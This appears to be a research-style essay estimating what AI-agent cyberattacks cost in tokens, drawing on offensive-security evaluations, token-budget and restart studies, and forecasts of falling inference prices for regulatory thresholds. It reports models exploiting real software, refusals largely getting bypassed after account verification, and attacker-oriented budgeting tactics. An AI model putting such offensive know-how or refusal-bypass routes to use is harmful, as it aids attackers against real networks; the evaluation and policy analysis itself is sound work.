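Some hacking tasks clearly require a minimum number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task with the time a skilled person needs, for 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The two rise roughly in proportion. An agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work, although individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. A fixed cap on tokens per attempt therefore rules out the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack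 on a simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 3 million, even a thousand attempts at it would probably all fail.

The 8% of tasks that AISI's agents solved only after 10 million tokens may be similar. But AISI made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and more runs of 10 million tokens might have solved some of these tasks.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

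On The Last Ones, AISI let most of the recent models use up to 100 million tokens a run. In AISI's April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and was still making progress when it reached the cap. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Average steps are a poor guide to price, because an attacker who needs control of the whole network must complete the attack, and Opus 4.6 never did. By May, AISI reported, a newer version of Mythos had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

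A model's progress can level off because it is stuck, in which case more tokens only add to the cost, or because it has little left to gain. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still making progress on The Last Ones near 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had got stuck, while the newer Mythos had little left to gain. AISI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

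McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger token cap varied widely outside hacking. Raising the cap from 16 million to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 percentage points, and raising it from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench added as little. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added almost 12 points. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. A test that stops there doesn't measure the highest success rate, though it may well have passed the cap at which each success costs least.

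Continuing a very long session can also work less well than starting again. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, where every submission gets a score. They ranked the results with Elo ratings, as in chess. The best of ten fresh attempts beats a single attempt ten times out of eleven, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. Starting again repeatedly and keeping the best result therefore adds 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Continuing a single session often added more than that early on, and less towards the end.

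On one packing problem, the crossover came at 38 million tokens, which suggests splitting a budget of 100 million into three sessions. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, which means winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short ones by 355 points, or about 89%. Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits early to an approach, then finds it hard to abandon, and really reconsiders it only in a fresh session. They could not read the crossover for this problem off the average curve for its benchmark, so an attacker would have to measure it on the task itself or guess.

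### Can an attacker spot a failing run?

An attacker who could recognise failing runs early would do better to stop only those than to apply a fixed cap to every run. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of failure in 147,002 recorded runs of agents repairing software bugs. They tried counts of the agent's actions, the text of its first steps and a small language model trained to predict failure. When comparing a successful and a failed run at the same bug after 20,000 tokens, these methods picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance.

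The methods were somewhat better at distinguishing easy bugs from hard ones. Attempts at the same bug mostly ended the same way, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the model and harness. This is more evidence that retrying a task helps less than the average success rate suggests.

Srinivasan and colleagues then replayed the records with a total of 75,000 tokens for each bug. Replacing runs that looked bad to the monitor solved up to two percentage points more bugs than replacing runs at random, almost entirely because the monitor didn't stop runs on easy bugs. But letting every run continue solved more bugs with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule they tried. The restarts probably came too early. By 20,000 tokens, only a third of the runs in the largest set had edited any code, and each replacement had to use tokens finding its way around the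 program again.

Stopping rules can still save money for someone with many tasks. *GainCtrl* (2026) presents a method that predicts how much an agent would gain by continuing and stops it when the predicted gain is small. The method used 22 to 65% fewer tokens while keeping 97 to 99% of the quality.

What the next run inherits matters as well. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) considers agents that carry the record of a failed attempt into the next one, where it may mislead them. If the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ and every later one with probability *p*₁, the chance of success within *K* attempts is

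*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)]

If the first attempt has a 5% chance of success and each later one has 2%, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is about 42%. It would be 72% if every attempt started clean and had a 5% chance. Yet some of the earlier work may be worth keeping. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system that restarts failing agents. It raised the share of bugs fixed from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new run kept the old one's code edits, but only to 66.8% when it started from nothing. A hacker could keep a stolen password or a map of the network for the next run and discard the rest, which would make that run shorter and more likely to succeed.

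### What newer models gain

A new model can lower the price of an attack in three ways. It may solve tasks that earlier models could not (reach), solve them in a larger share of runs (reliability), or use fewer tokens per solution (efficiency). In the formula, reliability raises *p* and efficiency lowers *c*, while reach makes it possible to price an attack that earlier models could not carry out.

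McFadyen and colleagues measured reach, reliability and tokens per solution on six benchmarks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it, so a single lucky success didn't count. Newer models had greater reach on all six and were more reliable on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models take on harder tasks, which need more tokens, and this could partly explain those two exceptions, but the pattern was much the same on tasks that every model could solve. The token saving was largest in hacking, where all three changes lower the price of a success. However, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, and an attacker who knew which ones could use the older model for those.

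Much of the progress is in how far models get with more tokens, so a low cap on each attempt hides more of it with each generation. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

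Newer models also get more out of one long run. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget into shorter runs tended to help newer models less on all five benchmarks in the table above. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The cap that gives the lowest cost per success for an older model may therefore be too low for its successor.

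For the most capable models, the choice of when to restart is starting to matter less. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, with their hacking safeguards switched off, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). When nearly every run succeeds, an attacker pays for few failed runs, so a success costs about as much as one run.

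## What have AI cyberattacks been measured to cost?

In published tests, one success at a hacking task has cost from less than 50 cents to a few thousand dollars in tokens. The costs vary mostly because the tasks differ, and include both competition puzzles and flaws in real operating systems, but evaluators also count costs differently. The table lists the main figures, except Irregular's $224 and $965 and the CyberGym results. As far as the data allow, each recalculated price is total spending, at the model's own token prices, divided by the number of successful runs.

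| Model and date of report | Task | Success rate | Published cost per success | Recalculated | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Irregular's challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 83% | $10.80 | $15.10 | Solved challenges only |
| GPT-5.2 | Irregular's challenges: network attacks | 100% | $3.70 | $5.20 | Solved challenges only |
| GPT-5.2 | Irregular's challenges: evading detection | 73% | $12.90 | $18.10 | Solved challenges only |
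| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | Cybench, $2.10 cap | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 | All runs |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | Cybench, $2.10 cap | 79.5% | $1.31 | $0.44 | All runs |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, July 2026 | Cybench, $2.10 cap | 65.8% | $1.43 | $0.48 | All runs, a third of them refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cybench, $2.10 cap | 9.4% | $0.42 | $0.14 | All runs, 90.6% of them refusals |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | Cybench, $2.10 cap | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 | All runs |
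| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | Cybench, $0.80 cap | 76.1% | $1.03 | $0.34 | All runs |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | Cybench, $2.10 cap | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 | All runs |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, July 2026 | Cybench, $0.75 cap | 43.9% | $3.78 | $1.29 | All runs |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 | AISI tasks that both this model and the next always solved | 100% | $12.50 | $12.50 | All runs |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | The same AISI tasks | 100% | $0.28 | $0.28 | All runs |
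| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Severe flaws in small Chrome extensions | 3 in 200 extensions | $90 | $90 | All runs, without human checking |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New flaws in OpenBSD | Several dozen in 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 in total | Under about $550 | All runs, flaws of any severity |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New flaws in FFmpeg | Several in several hundred runs | About $10,000 in total | – | All runs |
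| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Exploits for known Linux flaws | Over half of 40 | Under $2,000 | Perhaps under $4,000 | Successful attempts only |

### Averages that leave out the unsolved challenges

The GPT-5.2 prices come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the model. Irregular ran the tests, allowing up to 1,000 turns at each challenge, and calculated the cost per success with the method it later proposed that everyone use. GPT-5.2 never failed a network challenge, so the network price is the average cost of a run.

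The published prices are too low because they use GPT-5's per-token rates for GPT-5.2, which costs more. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5* lists $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.125 for cached input (text the provider has recently processed and stored) and $10 for output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists $1.75, $0.175 and $14. Each rate is 40% higher, so multiplying the published prices by 1.4 corrects them, whatever mix of tokens the runs used.

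A higher price per token doesn't necessarily mean a higher cost per success. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 reached a given quality for less money than its predecessor on several agent tests, because it used fewer tokens. The corrected prices already include any such saving, since they are based on the tokens GPT-5.2 used.

The averages also cover only the challenges that GPT-5.2 solved, which is harder to correct. An average success rate of 83% could mean that the model failed each challenge some of the time, or that it always solved five in six challenges and never solved the rest. In the second case, the published price leaves out the money spent on the hardest challenges.

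Leaving out unsolved challenges can make a better model look worse. Suppose one model solves nine challenges for $5 each and never solves a tenth. Its average cost per solved challenge is $5. A better model solves the same nine for $4 each and the tenth for $200. Its average is $23.60, nearly five times as high, even though it is cheaper on every challenge the first model solved. AISI avoided this problem by comparing models only on tasks that both solved. For a single model, an evaluator can follow Irregular's advice and report the amount spent on each unsolved challenge.

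### Cybench at up to $2.10 a run

Kassianik and colleagues published a price per solved challenge for seven of the models they tested on Cybench's 39 competition challenges. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate, 94.1%, at $1.16 per solved challenge. But that price is the total cost of three rounds of runs, $42.47, divided by the average number of challenges solved per round, 36.7. GPT-5.5 had about 110 successful runs over the three rounds, so its cost per success, as Irregular defines it, is $0.39.

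The $94.58 spent on Claude Opus 4.8 confirms that the totals cover all three rounds, since a single round of 39 runs capped at $2.10 each could have cost at most about $82. The error affects every model in the same way, so it doesn't change their order, but comparing these prices with Irregular's requires dividing them by three.

GPT-5.5 refused in seven of its 117 runs and solved the challenge in the other 110. Cybench is therefore too easy to show what a hard attack would cost with this model. The cap keeps expensive successes out of every model's results. If a model fails a challenge three times and spends $2.10 each time, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that a success costs more than about $3.30. The challenges have also been public since at least 2024, so models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

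The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash are more worrying than the small difference in price suggests. It is an open-weight model that refused nothing and solved 86.4% of the challenges at 48 cents per success. It made up for weaker judgement by using more commands, an average of 145 per run compared with 21 for GPT-5.5.

### The next success costs more

The marginal cost is what an attacker would pay for one more success, which an average price doesn't show. Kassianik and colleagues published enough data on DeepSeek V4 Flash to calculate it. They rescored the model's recorded runs as though the spending cap had been $0.80 instead of $2.10, counting any run that cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

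With a cap of $0.80 per run, 89 of the 117 runs succeeded, for a total of $30.43, or 34 cents per success. Raising the cap to $2.10 cost another $18.45 and turned 12 of the 28 failures into successes, at $1.54 each. These added successes cost four and a half times as much as the earlier ones, but the average cost per success rose only to 48 cents. By the published method of counting, the extra spending solved four more challenges at about $4.60 each.

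Someone with plenty of targets should therefore give up on each one after spending 80 cents and move to the next. Someone who needs one of the harder targets must pay the marginal cost, which would probably keep rising above $2.10 as the remaining challenges got harder. The benefit of a higher cap also depends on the model. In the same kind of replay, raising the cap added 18.8 percentage points to Claude Opus 4.8's success rate but only 2.6 to GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 had already solved nearly everything for less than 80 cents.

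### When refusals make an attack look cheap

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success in the table, at 14 cents, or 42 cents as published. It refused 106 of its 117 runs and succeeded in the other 11, a success rate of 9.4%. The refusals lowered that rate but added very little to the cost per success, because a refusal usually comes at the start of a run and costs almost nothing. Claude Fable 5's 117 refusals, for example, cost $1.64 in total, about 1.4 cents each.

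Each model had three runs at each of the 39 challenges, so Sol's 11 successes cover at most 11 challenges, while GPT-5.5's 110 cover at least 37. Sol's price of 14 cents applies to a small group of challenges, possibly the easiest or the most innocent-looking, and an attacker can't count on paying that for any of the others. An evaluator could prevent the misunderstanding by publishing the number of refusals and the number of different challenges solved next to the price.

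Attackers may also be able to get past the refusals. Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test after their account had passed the first level of OpenAI's user verification. Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 65.8% to 85.5%. They don't attribute the whole change to verification, because OpenAI may have altered its systems between the two tests, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse the second time. Still, a price that includes refusals depends on the account used, so a price measured with an unverified account may not hold for a criminal with a verified one.

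### Does money help defenders as much?

Kassianik and colleagues tested the same models on defense, using Boss of the SOC, a public competition from Splunk, which makes software for searching computer logs. The agent searches a fictional company's logs to reconstruct two attacks and answers 31 questions worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent receives a hint and loses points for it. As on Cybench, each agent attempted the full set three times.

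Larger budgets helped much less on the defensive questions. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 cost the most per success on Cybench among models with a $2.10 cap, but it cost the least per point on these questions. It scored 93.9% for $28.80, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% for $56.42 and ran more than twice as many searches and other commands.

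The researchers think extra money on Cybench pays for more exploration and more recovery from false starts, while in an investigation it often pays for further searches after the agent has already missed the crucial record. If that holds in practice, attackers gain more than defenders from each additional dollar of inference.

The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. Given only the questions, without any logs or tools, GPT-5.5 still scored 54.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%, probably because they had learned some of the answers from public material. A larger budget can't improve on an answer the model has already memorized. Other models had memorized much less (GPT-5.6 Terra scored 18.4%), so the comparison between models is unreliable too. The test also covers only one old set of logs and one part of a defender's work.

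### Finding new flaws in real software

Competition challenges have planted flaws and known solutions, but nobody knows in advance whether real software has a flaw to find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model to look for unknown flaws in widely used programs.

The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a security flaw. A simple harness then gave each agent a copy of the program with no internet access and a short request to find a flaw. Each agent concentrated on a different file, starting with the most promising. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

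A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would find the flaw. *What Claude Mythos Actually Costs to Run*, an article by the consultancy Liverton Security, still gives $50 as the cost of finding a specific vulnerability, though it mentions the $20,000 search.

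An attacker who needed a flaw that serious would have had to budget for the whole search, which cost 400 times as much. If any of the findings would do, and "several dozen" means at least 36, each cost less than about $550. One very serious flaw in a thousand runs is weak evidence for a price, because a similar search of another system could easily find none, or three.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library that nearly every major video service uses, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the researchers thought the flaw they describe in most detail would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

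They also tested exploit writing on its own. Mythos picked 40 flaws that looked exploitable from a list of 100 known and repaired flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It then tried to write programs that would give an ordinary user full control of an unrepaired machine, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. Liverton Security puts the cost of such exploits at under $2,000 each. If failed attempts cost no more than successful ones, including them would bring the cost to less than $4,000 per working exploit.

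That price applies to an attacker who already has an account on the machine. Mythos found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. A remote attack on the kernel therefore has no measured price, though the money spent on the scans would give a lower limit.

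Higher success rates can quickly reduce the cost of an exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model succeeded 181 times. If the number of attempts and the cost per attempt were the same, each success would have cost about one-ninetieth as much.

These totals leave out the cost of the people who checked the results. A standard tool automatically confirms the kind of memory error that Anthropic mostly looked for, but not other flaws, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Anthropic hired security professionals to examine the most severe findings before it reported them. In 198 reviews, they gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. An attacker could skip much of that work, because they only need a flaw that works and don't need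 an accurate severity rating.

Defenders may pay more for the same search because they have to repeat it as the code changes, while an attacker can search once and stop at the first useful flaw. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, a security company's account of its own testing, describes the findings as noisy and in need of heavy validation. Tenable estimates that continuous scanning would cost about $41,700 a month in tokens for each full-time employee, or up to $500,000 a year.

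The searches also may not have needed Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the companies with early access did not show that older models would have missed the same flaws. If a cheaper model could have found them, the minimum cost of finding them is below Anthropic's figures.

### Comparisons without dollar amounts

OpenAI's later reports give less information about cost. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI published only success rates from Irregular's tests, and they can't be compared with the GPT-5.2 results. GPT-5.4 scored lower in all three categories, even though it solved a hard challenge that GPT-5.2 could not, so the set of challenges had probably changed.

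OpenAI reported that a success on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of 11 long attack scenarios, cost 2.7 times less with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, a factor of 2.9, so the cost of a run probably changed little and nearly all of the saving came from paying for fewer failed runs. OpenAI didn't give a starting price, so the cost of a success could have fallen from $2,700 to $1,000 or from $27 to $10, and those prices would matter to very different attackers.

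The problem with GPT-5.2's token prices recurs in the cost comparison for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper "at assumed identical per-token pricing". But Falcon Internet, an internet company, lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 2.5 times Sol's prices of $4 and $20.

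Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, so a successful Astra run is cheaper only if it uses less than 40% as many tokens. The cost of each solved challenge also includes the failed runs. Astra solved about 2.5 times as many challenges, so if the two models had used the same number of tokens on the whole set, each solved challenge would have cost about the same with either. Astra's successful runs were shorter, which suggests that its cost per solved challenge was somewhat lower than Sol's. More importantly, Astra solved dozens of challenges that Sol never solved, so there is no Sol cost to compare for those.

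### What the dollars leave out

Almost all of these prices cover only tokens. A real attacker has other expenses, most of which would make a success cost more than the table shows.

Skilled labour may be the largest cost. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that defenders have long relied on a shortage of expert attackers. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces one, because the experts have more valuable targets. A model can ease the shortage without carrying out a whole attack if it speeds up the steps that used to take up most of an expert's time. The cost of an attack should still include the hours the expert has to work. Two hours at $100 an hour would add $200 to an attack whose tokens cost 39 cents.

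The cost of human guidance, which token prices leave out, is shrinking. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way to take over a system remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. For attacks that need so little guidance, the token price is closer to the full price.

Building the harness also costs money. A $5,000 harness adds $5,000 to the cost of a single attack but only $5 to each of a thousand, so leaving it out mainly understates the cost for an attacker with one target. Anthropic's harness was simple, which suggests that building one need not cost much. An attacker with a better harness than the evaluator's would need fewer tokens, so the published price would overstate that attacker's cost.

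The prices also exclude infrastructure. Kassianik and colleagues left out the computers on which their agents ran commands, and a criminal would also need servers that are hard to trace. Omitting these costs makes the published figures too low, though probably by less than omitting labour does. Access to the model can be a bigger obstacle than infrastructure. An attacker may have to pay for a verified account or spend time getting around refusals, while evaluators often test versions of a model that refuse less.

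A real target's defences raise the cost of a successful attack by making each run longer and less likely to succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that its simulated networks lack the monitoring that could interrupt an attack, and that the right path is easier to find in them because they contain less clutter than real networks. One of Irregular's browser tests ran without the sandbox that normally contains a break-in, so a complete attack would have needed another exploit.

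One of OpenAI's tests gives an idea of how much a target's defences can matter. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the security company Socket, describes how Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser. Investigators then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack, about 40% more time. On a network with people watching it, an attacker must also avoid detection, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists operational security, the skill of staying hidden, as one of GPT-5.5's remaining weaknesses.

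To make money from a successful break-in, a criminal still has to sell the data or collect a ransom, and then launder the proceeds. These expenses lower the amount a criminal can spend on an attack and still profit. If laundering and other fees took half of a $1,000 theft, the attack would be profitable only if it cost less than $500. Spies and saboteurs don't have these expenses because they don't need to turn a break-in into money.

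Some attackers pay less than the published costs. Someone using a stolen account gets the tokens for free, and an expert can steer the model away from dead ends that an unsupervised agent would spend tokens exploring.

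## What happens to a dollar threshold as inference gets cheaper?

A measured price is accurate, at best, only on the day of the test. Irregular warns that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. Suppose a regulator requires stronger safeguards once a break-in costs less than $1,000. A break-in that costs $5,000 in this year's test could cost well under $1,000 in next year's test.

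Attacks get cheaper mainly because somebody releases another model that can do the same work for less, so the developer of the tested model may have done nothing to cause the drop. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one proprietary model whose price changed after release.

### Three factors that can move apart

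The cost of a success depends on three quantities:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt uses 10 million tokens at $1 per million and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $500. Halving the token price, halving the number of tokens or doubling the success rate would each cut that to $250.

The price per token can rise even as the number of tokens needed falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed roughly 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. But GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

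Hacking tests show the opposite pattern too. At advertised prices, AISI found that 100 million tokens in a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Comparing these figures with the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved gives a rough idea of how many tokens each model used:

| Change of model | Price per token | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
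|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini to GPT-5.2, FrontierMath | Almost 3 times higher | 8.6 times fewer | Same | About 3 times lower |
| Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 71 times lower | About 1.6 times more | Same | 45 times lower |
| Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2, hacking | 1.8 times lower | About a quarter fewer | Same | 2.5 times lower |

The token counts for hacking are estimates because providers charge different rates for input, cached input and output, and the mix of these may differ between the network attack and the shorter tasks. GPT-5.5's saving over GPT-5.4 on Irregular's long attack scenarios came almost entirely from a higher success rate. Someone who followed only the price lists would have missed that saving and expected mathematics to get more expensive in 2025.

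### How fast do prices fall?

To measure the trend, researchers usually fix a score on a benchmark and compare what it cost to reach that score at different times. The main estimates are:

| Source | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score on one of six benchmarks, using the price per token | To early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | May 2024 to February 2025 | 24.5 times |
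| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer on AIME (harder competition mathematics) | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on AIME-style problems | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32.2) |
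| Epoch AI | A given level of ability | Published February 2026 | Very roughly 5 to 10 times |

The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals. Erol and colleagues reported halving times of 2.6 months for MATH-500 and 7.1 months for AIME, which are converted to yearly factors in the table.

The researchers disagree partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's early estimate used the price of a token, but reasoning models write far more tokens to reach an answer, so the price of an answer falls more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on the benchmark. In 2026 Epoch AI accepted this criticism of its earlier figures, and added that they were probably unusually prone to distortion from models having learned the benchmark questions in training.

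The highest figures also rest on very little data. The 900-fold rate matches a trend line through only four models, released within seven months of 2024. Over that period, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents per million tokens, and extending the trend to a full year gives 900-fold. Even with more data, the rate depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on the same questions fell 40-fold a year, but dividing the first price in that series by the last gives about 27-fold.

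The level of ability affects how fast prices fall even more than the method does. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their GPQA-Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. An attack that has only just become possible is more like the highest band, so its cost is likely to fall quickly, which makes a threshold harder to set. Prices also fell faster among the models that offered the best score for their price (5.3-fold on GPQA-Diamond) than among all models (3.8-fold). An attacker can choose from the first group, so the faster rate applies.

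None of these estimates is about hacking. SWE-bench Verified is the closest, since it also has an agent working on real software, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include a price increase. AISI's comparisons are about hacking, but each involves only two models. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6 and cost 2.5 times less per task. At that rate, the cost would fall 15-fold in a year. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 gives a fall of more than 9,000-fold, which is not a usable forecast.

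A five- to tenfold fall in price each year is therefore a reasonable working range, though real attacks may get cheaper more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI points out that developers often produce cheap models by training small ones to imitate larger ones, and that these models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle elsewhere. It also expects that models below some size can't be good general agents, which would eventually slow the fall in price.

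### Why the best models still cost more

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model has meanwhile risen 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before. An attack that only the newest model can carry out may therefore be very expensive at first and get cheaper as other models catch up, so a high price at release is weak evidence that the attack will stay unaffordable.

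Market prices in 2026 are harder to interpret. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the effective price firms paid for tokens had fallen 41% since March, a rate that would cut the price to about a third over a year. *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the average price weighted by use fell 39% in November alone.

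An average like this can fall without any model getting cheaper. If half of all tokens come from a $10 model and half from a $1 model, the average is $5.50. If buyers then shift to one-fifth and four-fifths, it drops to $2.80. The drop shows that people are buying cheaper tokens, but not how much the same ability costs. List prices don't track the price of a fixed ability either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, which means they fall 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. But today's economy models can do much more than those of a few years ago, so the price of a fixed ability has fallen faster.

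*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes token prices falling during the year while rents rose for GPUs, the processors that run AI models. An attacker who buys tokens from a provider therefore pays less per token, while one who rents GPUs to run a private copy of a model pays more in rent.

The cost of using a closed model also depends on whether the attacker pays by subscription or per token. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that the use included in a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at the per-token prices that developers pay, or 70 times as much. At the full discount, Irregular's $965 network attack would cost about $14. A provider can limit or close a subscription, so an attacker may not be able to use all of it, but an evaluator who quotes only per-token prices may still overstate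 the attacker's cost considerably.

### How long until an attack crosses the threshold?

If an attack costs *C* today and the price falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will cost *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. It reaches the threshold *T* when

*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln *g*

With a threshold of $1,000, this gives:

| Yearly fall in price | $2,000 attack | $10,000 attack | $100,000 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
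| 1.7 times | 1.3 years | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 3 times | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 times | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 0.3 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 31 times | 0.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |

The time an attack takes to reach the threshold depends on the logarithm of today's price, so even a large error in that price moves the date relatively little. An estimate based on one success in 100 runs could be five times the real price. If prices fall tenfold a year, the attack would then reach the threshold about eight months earlier than expected.

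Uncertainty about *g* matters more when an attack's current cost is far above the threshold. Under the confidence interval for GPQA-Diamond, the cost of an attack could fall from $100,000 to $1,000 in 1.9 to 5.1 years. If prices for the relevant kind of task are rising, as the interval for software bugs allows, the cost won't fall to $1,000.

The price also falls in jumps, although the formula treats the decline as smooth. It stays the same until a cheaper model comes out, and then it may drop sharply, as it did with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The date the formula gives is best read as a rough deadline for testing again.

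### Costs that do not fall

An attack may also have costs that don't depend on the price of inference, such as servers, a specialist's time or costly checks of whether each attempt worked. If these add up to *F* per success and only the inference part *C* gets cheaper, the total after *t* years is

*F* + *C*/*g*^*t*

The total can never fall below *F*. If *F* is at least as large as the threshold, cheaper inference alone will never bring the attack under it. Otherwise, the crossing time becomes

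*t* = ln[*C*/(*T* − *F*)] / ln *g*

If one success takes $100,000 of inference and inference prices fall tenfold each year, its cost will reach a $1,000 threshold in two years. Adding $200 for two hours of a specialist's time would delay that only to 2.1 years. Non-inference costs totaling $900 would delay it to three years, and $1,000 would prevent it.

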